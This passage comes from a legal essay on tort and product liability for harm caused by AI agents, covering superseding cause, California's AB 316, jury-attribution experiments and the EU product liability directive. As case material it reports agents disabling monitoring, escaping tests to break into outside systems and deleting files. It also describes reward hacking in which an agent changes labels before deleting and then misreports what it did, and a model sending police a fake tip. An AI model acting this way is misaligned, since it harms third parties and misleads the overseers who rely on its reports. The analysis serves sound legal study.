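If a company's safety research becomes evidence against it, the company may do less safety research. Ramakrishnan takes this objection very seriously. Investigating a risk creates a record that can show both that the product caused an injury and that its maker knew it might. Manufacturers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive not to investigate. Ramakrishnan considers this incentive more worrying with AI because the companies that claimants would sue hold so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks.

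California's complaint gives companies some reason to worry that their disclosures will be used against them. OpenAI disclosed that its agents could disable monitoring, and within weeks the state quoted the disclosure in court papers. A cautious lawyer at another laboratory might well advise colleagues to publish less.

But comparing Alder with Birch shows that the penalty for candour is smaller than it first appears. When a risk is already public, one more warning barely changes what a reasonable developer should have known. Alder can also use its report as evidence of diligence if it acted on what it found. Part of California's case is about false reassurance, and penalising that gives companies a reason to be more candid.

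Disclosure adds the most legal risk when a discovery is new, which is also when candour is most valuable. A developer that finds an unfamiliar kind of deception in its model can publish the finding, which creates evidence that it knew, or stop investigating and hope no harm results. Strict liability would only partly solve this. Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of bad conduct would still expose a developer to punitive damages, and that a developer who must pay regardless of fault has even more reason to avoid creating evidence that its model caused the harm.

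Some states limit developers' choice about whether to disclose risks. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois will have laws for frontier developers in force from the start of 2027. A developer that has to publish cannot avoid liability by saying nothing. A compulsory framework may be weaker evidence of what one company believed, since its lawyers may list every risk in the statute, but it is better evidence of what the industry knows. However, a company can still comply with vague language and choose how thoroughly to look for risks.

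Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could also impose extra damages on developers that failed to discover or disclose harm they caused, and on those that never hired independent investigators. These damages would give developers a financial reason to investigate, but Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough and concludes that independent inspectors need legal powers before harm occurs.

Another possibility is to restrict the use of safety research in court. American courts already exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident if the claimant offers it to prove negligence, so that defendants will not be afraid to fix things. A similar rule for published research would encourage candour, but victims often have no other way to find out what the developer knew. A broad rule could therefore create liability gaps in cases where the developer was plainly careless.

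### Users who accept the risk and strangers who do not

A warning can also protect the developer, depending on who is suing. Suppose the software company clearly tells the retailer that its agent sometimes deletes files it should keep, and that customers must maintain separate backups. The retailer ignores this and loses its own sales records. The company can argue that the retailer accepted the risk, or was at least partly at fault, and their contract may well decide the question. This defence has limits. Under English law, for example, a customer does not accept the risk merely by knowing about a notice that excludes liability for negligence.

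The supplier never saw the warning or agreed to the risk, and the retailer had no authority to accept that risk on the supplier's behalf. The warning may help the supplier by making the retailer's carelessness easier to prove, but the software company could also use it to shift fault onto the retailer. If the retailer is bankrupt and each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, a clear warning to the retailer could leave the supplier with less money.

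Developers also issue general warnings, as OpenAI and other companies did when they urged organisations to strengthen their cyber defences. People who hear about a risk have not necessarily accepted it, just as people who know that drivers speed on their street have not agreed to be hit. A court might still reduce an award to a victim that ignored a well-known danger, for instance by leaving passwords on a public page. California objects to the general idea, arguing that people who depend on networked computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own tests when their agents broke into other organisations' systems, so there was no customer who could have accepted the risk.

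## Whether an agent's own choice breaks the chain of causation

A careless developer that could have foreseen the harm can still argue that the agent itself decided to do the damage, and that this decision should relieve the developer of liability. American lawyers call a later event that has this effect a superseding cause. The doctrine developed mostly in cases about thieves, careless drivers and storms.

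### The guard and the thief

A security firm posts a guard at a warehouse to keep thieves out. He props the loading door open to smoke and forgets to close it, and a thief walks in and steals a customer's televisions. The customer sues the security firm, which replies that the thief, not its guard, stole them.

Section 442 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, lists six things for a court to consider:

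- whether the later event caused a different kind of harm from the one that the carelessness threatened;
- whether the event looks extraordinary in hindsight;
- whether it was independent of the situation that the defendant created, or a normal result of it;
- whether it was due to a third person's act or failure to act;
- whether that act wronged the victim and makes the third person liable;
- how culpable the third person was.

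Leaving a warehouse door open creates a risk of theft, so a theft that follows is not extraordinary. The firm's strongest points are that the thief acted deliberately, broke the law and owes the customer for the televisions.

Those points fail under section 449. If the defendant's conduct was careless because somebody was likely to act in a certain way, the defendant stays liable when somebody does, even if the act is a crime. Leaving the door open was careless because a thief might use it, so the firm can't use the theft as a defence. The California Supreme Court has approved this rule. The firm would have a better defence if the intruder had instead used the warehouse phone to defraud someone in another state, because that risk isn't what made leaving the door open careless.

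Real juries find this question difficult. In *Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc.* (2019), a taxi driver left his cab unlocked in a high-crime area with the key in the ignition. Two teenagers who had been drinking and smoking marijuana stole it. One of them nodded off at the wheel, hit another car, drove onto the pavement to get away and severely injured a pedestrian. Jurors found that the taxi driver was careless, that both the theft and an accident were foreseeable, and that his carelessness was a proximate cause of the pedestrian's injuries. But they also found that the accident was outside the scope of the risk he had created, so he won. The Connecticut Supreme Court ordered a new trial because those findings contradicted each other.

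The Restatement (Third) replaces the list with the test behind the example of the hunter's shotgun. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, and section 34 applies the same limit when "a force of nature or an independent act" also helped cause the harm. (Both sections are about physical harm, so a court would have to extend them to cover stolen data.)

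Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, illustrate section 34 with a badly made car that stalls on a railway crossing. In one version, a train driver deliberately runs it over out of malice, and in another, a sinkhole swallows it. The carmaker escapes liability in both versions because nobody could reasonably have expected what happened, so the driver's malice makes no difference to the result.

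Goldberg and Zipursky object that section 34 recommends a new rule rather than restating what courts do. Judges often refuse to hold a background party liable for a wrongdoer's act, even when that act was fairly predictable. For example, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer over a terrorist bombing. If Goldberg and Zipursky are right about the case law, it matters whether an AI agent counts as a wrongdoer in its own right.

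### A person, a storm or neither

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, OpenAI might argue that its agents' decision to attack was a superseding cause. Under section 449 or section 34, that argument should fail, because the danger of a break-in is what made the unmonitored tests careless. The argument would be little stronger under section 442. The attack was hardly extraordinary after what OpenAI's staff had seen in May and June, and the agents were running only because OpenAI had started them.

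OpenAI might still want the court to treat the agents' choice as a free human act, because people tend to regard a deliberate act as the real cause of what follows. That argument is awkward under an older Connecticut formula, which requires a superseding cause either to overwhelm the defendant's negligence entirely or to be the culpable act of "a human being who is legally responsible". An agent is neither human nor legally responsible for anything.

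Treating the agent as a person would also have a perverse result. If the customer loses against the security firm, he can at least sue the thief. Hugging Face could not sue the agents. Courts normally use this doctrine to choose between two wrongdoers, but here they would create a liability gap by releasing the only one able to pay.

Comparing the agent to a storm helps OpenAI less, because a defendant escapes liability for a natural event only if the harm was outside the risks that made its conduct careless. The comparison is also inaccurate, because storms arrive whether or not anybody has been careless, while a developer trains the agent, gives it a task and switches it on.

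The best answer is that an agent's choice does not break the chain of causation, because it is how a risk someone took turned out. If a man lets an untrained dog loose in a field of sheep, the dog picks which sheep to chase, but nobody would call its choice an independent event that came between the man and the dead sheep. The same reasoning applies when an agent deletes a supplier's drawings after a manager gave it permission to delete anything. The only remaining question is the ordinary one of whether the harm was among the risks that made the manager careless.

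Connecticut courts no longer allow a superseding cause defence when the later actor was merely negligent, because a jury can give each careless party a percentage of the damages. They still allow it for unforeseeable crimes, intentional wrongs and forces of nature, where the law does not permit that division. A developer could argue that an agent's choice should be treated like these exceptions, since an agent can't bear a percentage either. However, the Connecticut Supreme Court explains that the defence exists to spare a slightly careless defendant from paying for somebody else's much greater fault. That unfairness does not arise when the later actor is the developer's own software.

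The defence is strongest when an agent does something remote from the risk that the developer neglected. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Another developer's agent might do the same, leading officers to break down an innocent man's door. If the developer carelessly let the agent email strangers unsupervised, false messages were an obvious danger, and a police search is a normal response to a tip. If its only mistake was to leave a customer database poorly protected, the broken door has little to do with that mistake, and the developer should win. It would win just as easily if a human tester had sent the tip.

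### Flaws in another company's software

OpenAI could also argue that the real cause of the attack was the defective code in another company's package store that let OpenAI's agents get out.

In California, the timing alone would make it difficult for OpenAI to blame the programmer. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a standard jury instruction, a defendant who blames a third party has to prove, among other things, that the third party's misconduct came after the defendant's own and was highly unusual. The programmer made the mistake years before OpenAI started its test, so the flaw was already there, like a rotten fence when the man let his dog out. Also, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor can't avoid responsibility just because another person,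 condition or event was also a substantial factor.

OpenAI could not have known about these particular flaws. But it was testing whether its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, so it had reason to expect that they might find some in the software around them. The harm was within that risk, even though it happened in an unexpected way.

The question is harder when the deployer took some precautions. Suppose the furniture retailer gives its agent read-only access to the cloud account, and the agent exploits a flaw in the provider's software to give itself permission to delete. The retailer may not have been careless at all, in which case the supplier's claim fails and a court need not consider superseding cause. If the retailer was careless in some other way, perhaps by leaving the agent unattended for a week, the result depends on why that was careless. A buyer of bill-reading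 software would not normally expect it to exploit security flaws. The software company is in a worse position than the retailer if it knew that its agents looked for ways around permissions.

The supplier might also sue the cloud provider for the flaw, and the provider would argue that the agent's attack was the superseding cause. The provider would face the same difficulty as the security firm, since a security flaw matters mainly because somebody may exploit it. But Goldberg and Zipursky's fertiliser case suggests some judges would be sympathetic to the argument, and a company that supplies software may owe no duty to a stranger who has lost only money. The provider and the other companies could also argue over what percentage of the damages each should pay, which is a separate question from whether any of them escapes liability entirely.

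### What people think caused the harm

Jurors usually decide whether a cause is superseding, and their common sense may not follow the Restatements. *Proximate Cause Explained*, an essay in experimental jurisprudence, describes legal realists who think judges use causal language to disguise a moral judgment about who should be responsible. If they are right, ordinary intuitions about AI could matter as much as the formal rules.

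*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested those intuitions in five online experiments with British and American participants. Each participant read a short story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far the user and the AI each caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

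In the first experiment, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI to make money, which it did by hacking. On average, they rated the AI 80 for causation and the user 42. The second experiment divided about 160 people into three groups and varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who decided what | User, causation | AI, causation | User, blame | AI, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
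| User asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI decided to seek power, then chose hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The first row describes misuse, and the other two describe misalignment. Once the AI chose the means, people saw it as the main cause. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference, even though an AI deciding to seek power sounds more alarming than one misunderstanding a request for money. On this evidence, a user's share of perceived responsibility falls sharply at a fairly modest level of autonomy and then levels off.

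The third experiment, with another 160 people, swapped the roles. When an AI asked a human for money and the human chose to hack, participants rated the human about 92 for causation, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same choice. People seem to treat an AI's decision as a real cause, but a slightly weaker one than a person's.

A fourth experiment, again with about 160 participants, added the developer. In the misuse story, the developer had found in testing that its AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the misalignment story, the developer had skipped the security tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants rated the developer's causal role at 78 in the misuse story and 82 in the misalignment story, although the developer was furthest from the theft. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, significantly in the misalignment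 story, but left the AI's largely unchanged.

Participants were quite willing to say that both the AI and the developer caused the losses, so a developer may struggle to convince a jury that its agent was the sole cause. A user or deployer has more to gain from this argument. That could create a gap for victims when the developer is bankrupt or cannot be identified, because the user may be the only one they can sue.

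The fifth experiment suggests that how lawyers describe an agent could affect how much people think its user caused the harm. Another 160 people read stories that split the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and a separate tool, which carried it out. In the misalignment version, the user's causation score was 25, compared with 51 when the AI was a single system, even though the user did the same thing in both. Many real agents combine a model from one company with tools from another, so a defence lawyer could truthfully describe them this way.

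These scores are not predictions of verdicts. The participants read one kind of story, heard no lawyers or judge, and did not have to decide who should pay. They could also give everyone a high score, whereas jurors who divide fault must assign shares that add up to 100%.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California bars civil defendants from using one version of the argument. AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026).

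The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used the defence successfully, and cited the Air Canada case as an attempt to do so. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even when it was relevant to causation or foreseeability. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify what defendants could still argue.

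The final text allows "any other affirmative defense", along with evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or entities. A developer in California can therefore still argue that:

- the harm would have happened without its AI;
- nobody could reasonably have foreseen harm of that kind;
- the user, another company or the victim was partly or wholly at fault.

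A defendant can also still deny that it was careless, because the claimant must still prove negligence under AB 316. Lotz reports that LASST claims in its complaint against OpenAI that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". AB 316 would stop OpenAI from replying that the agents acted alone, but it does not make LASST's claim legally correct.

The forbidden argument is hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. A developer may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but may argue that it did something no careful developer could have expected, and the evidence for the two arguments may be identical. The most sensible reading is that a court may not treat the agent's choice as a free human act that ends the developer's liability, but may still consider how surprising that choice was. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a legal commentary, calls the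 prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The ban may matter more when jurors divide fault. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues showed that some people will assign fault to the AI system itself if allowed to. A defendant in California who asked a jury to do that would be using a partial form of the forbidden defence, and a judge should probably refuse to allow it. Some defence lawyer will eventually ask whether the word "entity" in the statute could include an AI agent.

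### Federal officials and the hammer

Ferguson, the FTC chairman, would reject the defence without needing a new statute. At a Reuters event, he objected to "anthropomorphizing" AI and denied that agents "have wills and desires of their own". Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) reports that he compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wields it should suffer the consequences.

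Ferguson's hammer comparison gives the right result for the Hugging Face attack, because a hammer can't be a superseding cause. It works less well when the developer and the deployer are different companies. A toolmaker isn't liable when a customer hits someone with a hammer that has no defect, so the comparison, taken literally, would protect the software company and leave the retailer to pay. It also offers little guidance when nobody aimed the tool at the victim. The law on dogs is a better guide because it already deals with things that choose their own targets.

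Ferguson's confidence in existing law is more plausible for consumer protection than for crime. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that law professor Paul Ohm agreed at a Senate hearing that agents are not independent of their creators, but warned that hacking laws are poorly equipped to handle them. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally. Rejecting the agent's independence makes it easier to say whose tool it was, but does not show that this person intended the access.

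Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed less than six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, has the same limitation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who "utilizes AI" to access or damage computers illegally, including by "employing AI agents" to take data. It treats the agent as the criminal's instrument, which fits a case where a gang sends an agent to rob a bank. The order creates no new offence, so prosecutors still have to prove the state of mind that existing statutes require, and it gives victims no right to sue.

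Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and "no one could be liable under current law". The warning is too broad for negligence claims like the one Hugging Face could bring, but it is a serious concern where a developer took reasonable care. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would expose developers to liability for not reasonably limiting their models' ability to hack. It would leave little room for a superseding cause defence after a break-in, because those limits are meant to prevent such hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would go further by holding developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

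## Whether a misaligned goal is a product defect

Product liability law already makes some manufacturers pay for harm that they took every care to prevent. When a glass bottle explodes and cuts a shopper, she has to show that the bottle was defective and that the defect injured her, but she does not have to find out who made a mistake at the bottling plant. If a misaligned goal is a defect in the same sense, people harmed by AI agents could recover from developers without proving negligence.

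### The American and European tests

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. Herbosch quotes the definitions from the volume of the Restatement (Third) on products, published in 1998.

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised".
- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and leaving out that alternative makes it not reasonably safe.
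- It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced those risks, and leaving them out makes it not reasonably safe.

Only the rule on manufacturing defects is truly strict. The rules on design and warnings depend on what was reasonable, so a claimant who attacks a design often has to prove much the same things as in a negligence claim.

Courts judge designs by two tests, and some use both. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. It is hard to say what people expect of an AI agent. The furniture retailer in the cloud storage example probably expected the agent to make a few mistakes, but not to rewrite a "do not delete" label.

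The risk-utility test compares the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the agent could ask for approval before it deletes anything permanently. This would take each customer ten minutes a year, which costs $10 if the customer's time is worth $60 an hour. Suppose also that one customer's agent in 2,000 wrongly destroys $100,000 worth of files each year, and that approval would prevent half of these losses. The approval step would then prevent an average of $25 in losses per customer each year at a cost of $10, so a court could find an agent without it defective.

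Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the EU has a single test: a product is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect" or than the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after the product goes on sale. The law's recitals, included in the version cited as *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), state more directly that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Recitals guide courts but do not create rules on their own.

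That nearly answers Matthias, at least on who pays. If a lift like the one in his example injured a passenger in the EU, its maker would be unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the lift had learned the dangerous behaviour in use. A passenger in the US would have more difficulty. Herbosch explains that the defect must exist when the buyer takes control of the product, which can be hard or impossible to prove if the buyer has trained it further.

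### Three ways to learn a bad goal

In the United States, the supplier who lost the drawings would need to know how the agent came to delete them. Suppose the software company rewarded the agent during training only for lowering bills, and the agent learned exactly that goal. Because training went as the company planned, any defect would be in the plan itself, which would make it a design defect. The supplier would have to show that the company could reasonably have used a better reward, perhaps one that penalised the agent for deleting other people's files.

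Now suppose the company had written a specification forbidding the agent to delete any file labelled as someone else's. (OpenAI publishes a document of this kind, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.) The company trained the agent to follow the specification, tested it carefully and found no problem. But its automated grader checked the labels only at the end of each task, so the agent learned that it could delete anything if it changed the label first.

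This agent departs from the company's written design even though the company took care, which fits the definition of a manufacturing defect almost word for word. If a court accepted that, the supplier could win by using the logs to show that the agent departed from the specification, without having to prove carelessness or propose a better design.

A misaligned goal is hard to classify as a manufacturing defect because every customer's agent has it. Lawyers usually think of a manufacturing defect as a flaw in a stray unit, such as one cracked bottle among thousands of sound ones, but there is no sound copy of this agent to compare it with. Each copy matches the trained model that the company intended to ship.

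A more general objection is that no manufacturer wants its products to hurt people, so almost every design defect falls short of what the maker wanted. If a ladder collapses because its drawings call for rungs that are too thin, it isn't the safe ladder its maker wanted, but the law calls this a design defect. If such failures counted as manufacturing defects, courts would hardly ever ask what was reasonable.

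Neither objection is conclusive. A manufacturing defect can affect thousands of units. If a factory uses the wrong steel for a year, every ladder it makes that year departs from the drawings. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court described a manufacturing defect as a difference either from the maker's intended result or from other units of the same product, so a claimant in California may not need a non-defective copy for comparison. The ladder objection is also weaker when the specification is precise. A tester can check whether an agent deletes labelled files, just as an inspector can check the grade of steel, but an instruction to "be helpful and avoid harm" is much more like the wish to build a safe ladder.

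Whether a misaligned goal is a product defect depends on what counts as the product's design. Herbosch describes a broad view, on which the design includes the training process, so a process that produces the wrong goal is a bad design. On a narrow view, the design includes only the finished system's operations, so training looks like manufacturing and bad training data looks like a faulty component. Herbosch would treat inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, partly because this would make more developers strictly liable, but found no established case law for doing so, even for training data.

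One possible test is whether the agent would learn to change labels again if the company retrained it by the same method. If it would, the fault lies in the method, and "design defect" is the more natural description. Under this test, the supplier would probably lose its claim to strict liability in this version of the case, because the grader would make the same mistake every time.

The supplier would do better if something had corrupted a single training run. Suppose the company had trained five versions by the same method, all of which left labelled files alone, and a bug then reversed part of the reward in the sixth. The sixth would resemble a contaminated batch of medicine, in which every pill is bad but earlier batches show what the company meant to make. In 2019, OpenAI researchers described a real but harmless case in which a coding mistake reversed the reward in one experiment. Because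 human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, the model learned to write little else.

Real failures may be harder to classify. OpenAI has said that one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face attack rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. The reward may have been badly designed, or the run may have gone wrong in a way its written design ruled out. Outsiders would need the training records to tell which, so a claimant in a similar case would be wise to plead both kinds of defect.

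The manufacturing theory could also lead lawyers to advise developers to write vague specifications, since a precise one would make the developer strictly liable for every departure from it. The European test avoids this problem because the safety that the public is entitled to expect does not depend on what the developer wrote down. For all three agents, a European court could ask whether the public is entitled to expect software to leave other people's labelled files alone.

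The flaw's presence in every copy would even help a European claimant. The recitals allow a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. After one successful case, the agent's other victims might not have to prove the defect again.

### What a safer agent would look like

An American claimant who alleges a design defect usually has to describe a reasonable alternative design. For AI agents, the obvious alternatives are different training, narrower permissions and monitoring.

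Different training would address the goal itself, but it is the hardest alternative to establish because the claimant has to show that the developer could have trained a safer agent that was still useful. Comparing models can help. For example, newer Claude models did less harm than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's recreated hacking test. However, the developer can reply that nobody knew how to train the safer model when it sold the older one. The directive also prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists.

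The case for narrower permissions is easier to make, because nobody has to understand what the agent learned. The company could have sold its agent with permanent deletion switched off, or with a confirmation step that customers couldn't remove. The company would probably answer that the retailer chose the permissions. The dispute would then be about whether the default settings were reasonable, a familiar kind of question for courts.

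Monitoring is a good alternative when the developer runs the agent on its own servers, because the developer can then include the monitor in the product. If the retailer downloads the agent and runs it privately, a court may see monitoring as the retailer's job.

Herbosch notes that the alternative could even be a product without AI. If people did the job safely before, a strict court could ask whether the company should have used AI at all. That argument will often fail, because an alternative that lacks the product's main advantages may not count as reasonable.

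*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco in April, shows how a claimant can plead that a safer design was available. Doe alleges that GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and wrote dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he used to harass her. She argues that the design fails both the consumer expectations test and the risk-utility test. She says OpenAI could have kept an earlier rule that made the model reject false premises, or required it to refuse to assess real, named people. She also alleges that OpenAI already used firm refusals to protect copyright. If that is true, OpenAI would struggle to argue that such refusals were technically impossible.

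Like the furniture supplier, Doe did not use the product that she says harmed her. Suing in California gives her an advantage because, under *Barker*, once a claimant proves that a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer would then have to justify the design of an agent that rewrites labels.

Herbosch suggests that adequate warnings may help a developer avoid product liability, and they generally have to reach the person using the product, not the person it harms. The software company might therefore defeat a claim that it failed to warn by telling the retailer that its agent sometimes deletes the wrong files, even though the supplier never received the warning. Under the European recitals, however, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

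### Whether software is a product

A misaligned goal can be a product defect only if the AI agent is a product, which is still uncertain in the United States. The Restatement defines products as tangible personal property, plus other things that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way. Mukherjee and Chang argue that there is a more basic problem. Product liability law deals with tools that have little autonomy and negligence law deals with persons, so in their view neither properly fits a partly autonomous thing that creates risks of its own.

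The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, after her teenage son killed himself. The company argued that the app was a service rather than a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the product liability claim. American courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, so the judge treated the app as a product only as far as the claim concerned design choices, such as failing to confirm users' ages and giving characters human mannerisms, rather than what the characters said.

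The judge also let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build the underlying model into the app. A similar argument could matter to the furniture supplier if the software company had built its agent on another developer's model and then gone bankrupt.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, places *Garcia* in a wider trend that began with social media, in which courts look at a system's function and design instead of asking whether software in general can be a product. On that approach, agents should be easier than chatbots to classify as products. When a chatbot encourages a delusion, its developer can say that the complaint is about words, whereas an agent that deletes a folder has acted more like a faulty machine. Greater autonomy could therefore help claimants on this point, contrary to what Mukherjee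 and Chang's argument suggests.

*Garcia* is a weak precedent, though. The judge decided only that the claim could go ahead, and later refused to let the defendants appeal early. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that intermediate wins like this one may give claimants false hope.

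Claimants have continued to bring strict liability claims. In June 2026, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) made the same two as Doe, for defective design and failure to warn. Florida's suit against OpenAI that month includes a strict liability claim among its ten counts, according to National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026). The article also mentions a consolidated action against OpenAI in California and a suit on behalf of a victim of a shooting at Florida State University.

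These claims are about what ChatGPT said to people, and none is known to involve an agent that broke into or damaged a computer system. Neither Doe nor Lines alleges a manufacturing defect. That makes sense for Doe, because she argues that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o "to never say no", and claiming that the model departed from its design would undermine her case. To allege a manufacturing defect, a claimant would have to believe that the developer intended a better model than the one it produced.

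Congress could remove the doubt about whether software is a product. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. The EU's directive already lists software as a product, and its recitals include AI systems, whether a customer installs them or uses them over the internet. The directive does not count information as a product, so European courts may still have to distinguish a chatbot's words from its design.

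### Proving what an agent learned

One bad deletion does not prove that an agent is defective. Herbosch emphasises that an imperfect system will sometimes make mistakes and that the claimant has to connect the damage to a defect. The supplier needs to show that the agent tends to make such deletions and that this tendency caused the loss of the drawings.

The best evidence would probably come from rerunning the agent, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. An expert for the supplier could restart the agent a hundred times from just before the deletion. If it changed the label in seventy of those runs, the original deletion was probably not a fluke. The expert could then add the missing confirmation step and repeat the runs to test the alternative design.

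The supplier would need the same model, the same surrounding software and the original logs, and the developer usually holds at least the first two. Developers also retire models quickly. According to Doe's complaint, OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, two months before she sued. A claimant should ask early for an order that makes the developer keep a working copy.

Developers may also have measured the problem themselves. Boone reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press it had created a framework for identifying when agents act in ways that do not match its instructions or goals. Records from such a framework could serve as a list of departures from the intended design, and a claimant would ask for them.

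The directive makes proof considerably easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the developer fails to do so. It must also presume one if the product lacks the logging features that safety law requires. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works internally. The developer can rebut each presumption or argue that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

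### Models and losses that product law leaves out

OpenAI never sold the research prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. American product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute products commercially, so it is a poor fit for an unreleased model. This may help explain why California is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance instead. In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them while experimenting. If so, its experimental models are more likely to escape than its public ones, and product liability law is less likely to cover them.

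The directive also covers companies that develop products for their own use, and it can apply once a product is first used commercially in the EU, even if nobody ever sells it. If a German manufacturer built an agent to run its own warehouse and the agent injured a visitor, the visitor might have a claim. It is less clear whether running a research model in a test counts as commercial use. A model that a company runs only in America would fall outside the directive.

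The directive also applies only to products that companies first market or use after 8 December 2026, so it would not have covered the summer's attacks. Agents already on sale by then stay under the 1985 rules. A later update that substantially changes one of these agents could bring it under the new rules, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as a new one.

The more serious limit is that the directive compensates only people, not companies. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. But it excludes property used only for work, and any data the victim uses for work, even if she also uses it privately. It also excludes leaks of personal data and purely financial losses.

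The furniture supplier is a company, so it would get nothing under the directive. A self-employed designer who lost the same drawings would also get nothing, because she used them for work. Hugging Face and the car rental firms that relied on PocketOS would be excluded too. A family whose photographs an agent deleted could claim if they could put a price on the loss or if their country's law compensates distress. A patient injured by a medical agent would have a much stronger case. American claimants face a similar obstacle, because US product liability law does not generally cover purely economic loss. Most of the known damage from agents in 2026 was to companies' computers, data and time, so calling a misaligned goal a defect would not have helped most of the victims.

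A developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes people who qualify for compensation, and it cannot reduce their award because someone else, such as a careless deployer, contributed to the damage. If the people responsible are bankrupt or nobody is liable under the directive, EU countries may, but need not, set up a scheme to compensate victims, preferably without using public money.

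## Whether undetectable misalignment excuses the producer

A family asks an AI agent to free up space in its online photo library. The agent changes the labels on several albums marked "keep", deletes the albums and reports that it removed only duplicates. The family is better placed than the furniture supplier, because the EU's product liability directive covers the loss of photographs that aren't used for work. If the family proves that the agent was defective, the developer's most promising reply is the development risks defence, which is that nobody could have found the defect beforehand. This defence seems to suit misalignment well, since an agent that behaves well in tests may hide the fault that the testers are looking for.

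### What the 2024 directive changed

Article 7(e) of the 1985 directive protected producers from liability if they could prove that the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went into circulation was not enough to discover the defect. The 2024 directive keeps this defence in Article 11(1)(e), but the relevant knowledge is now whatever existed when the product went on the market or into service "or during the period" when the manufacturer still controlled it.

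A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply software updates, which many developers can do for years. Suppose the developer launches the photo agent in January 2027, a university publishes a test in March that exposes the label-changing, and the agent deletes the albums in June. Under the 1985 wording, only what could be known in January would matter, but the new wording also requires the developer to explain why it could not have found the defect in March.

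A court would probably reject the argument that the word "or" lets a developer pick whichever date suits it. That reading would make the change pointless, and the directive's recitals refer to the period of control.

The directive also has a separate defence for defects that arise after sale, but Article 11(2) removes it when the defect is due to software within the manufacturer's control. The developer therefore could not avoid liability by showing that the agent learned the behaviour while sorting the family's photographs.

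### Countries that refuse the defence

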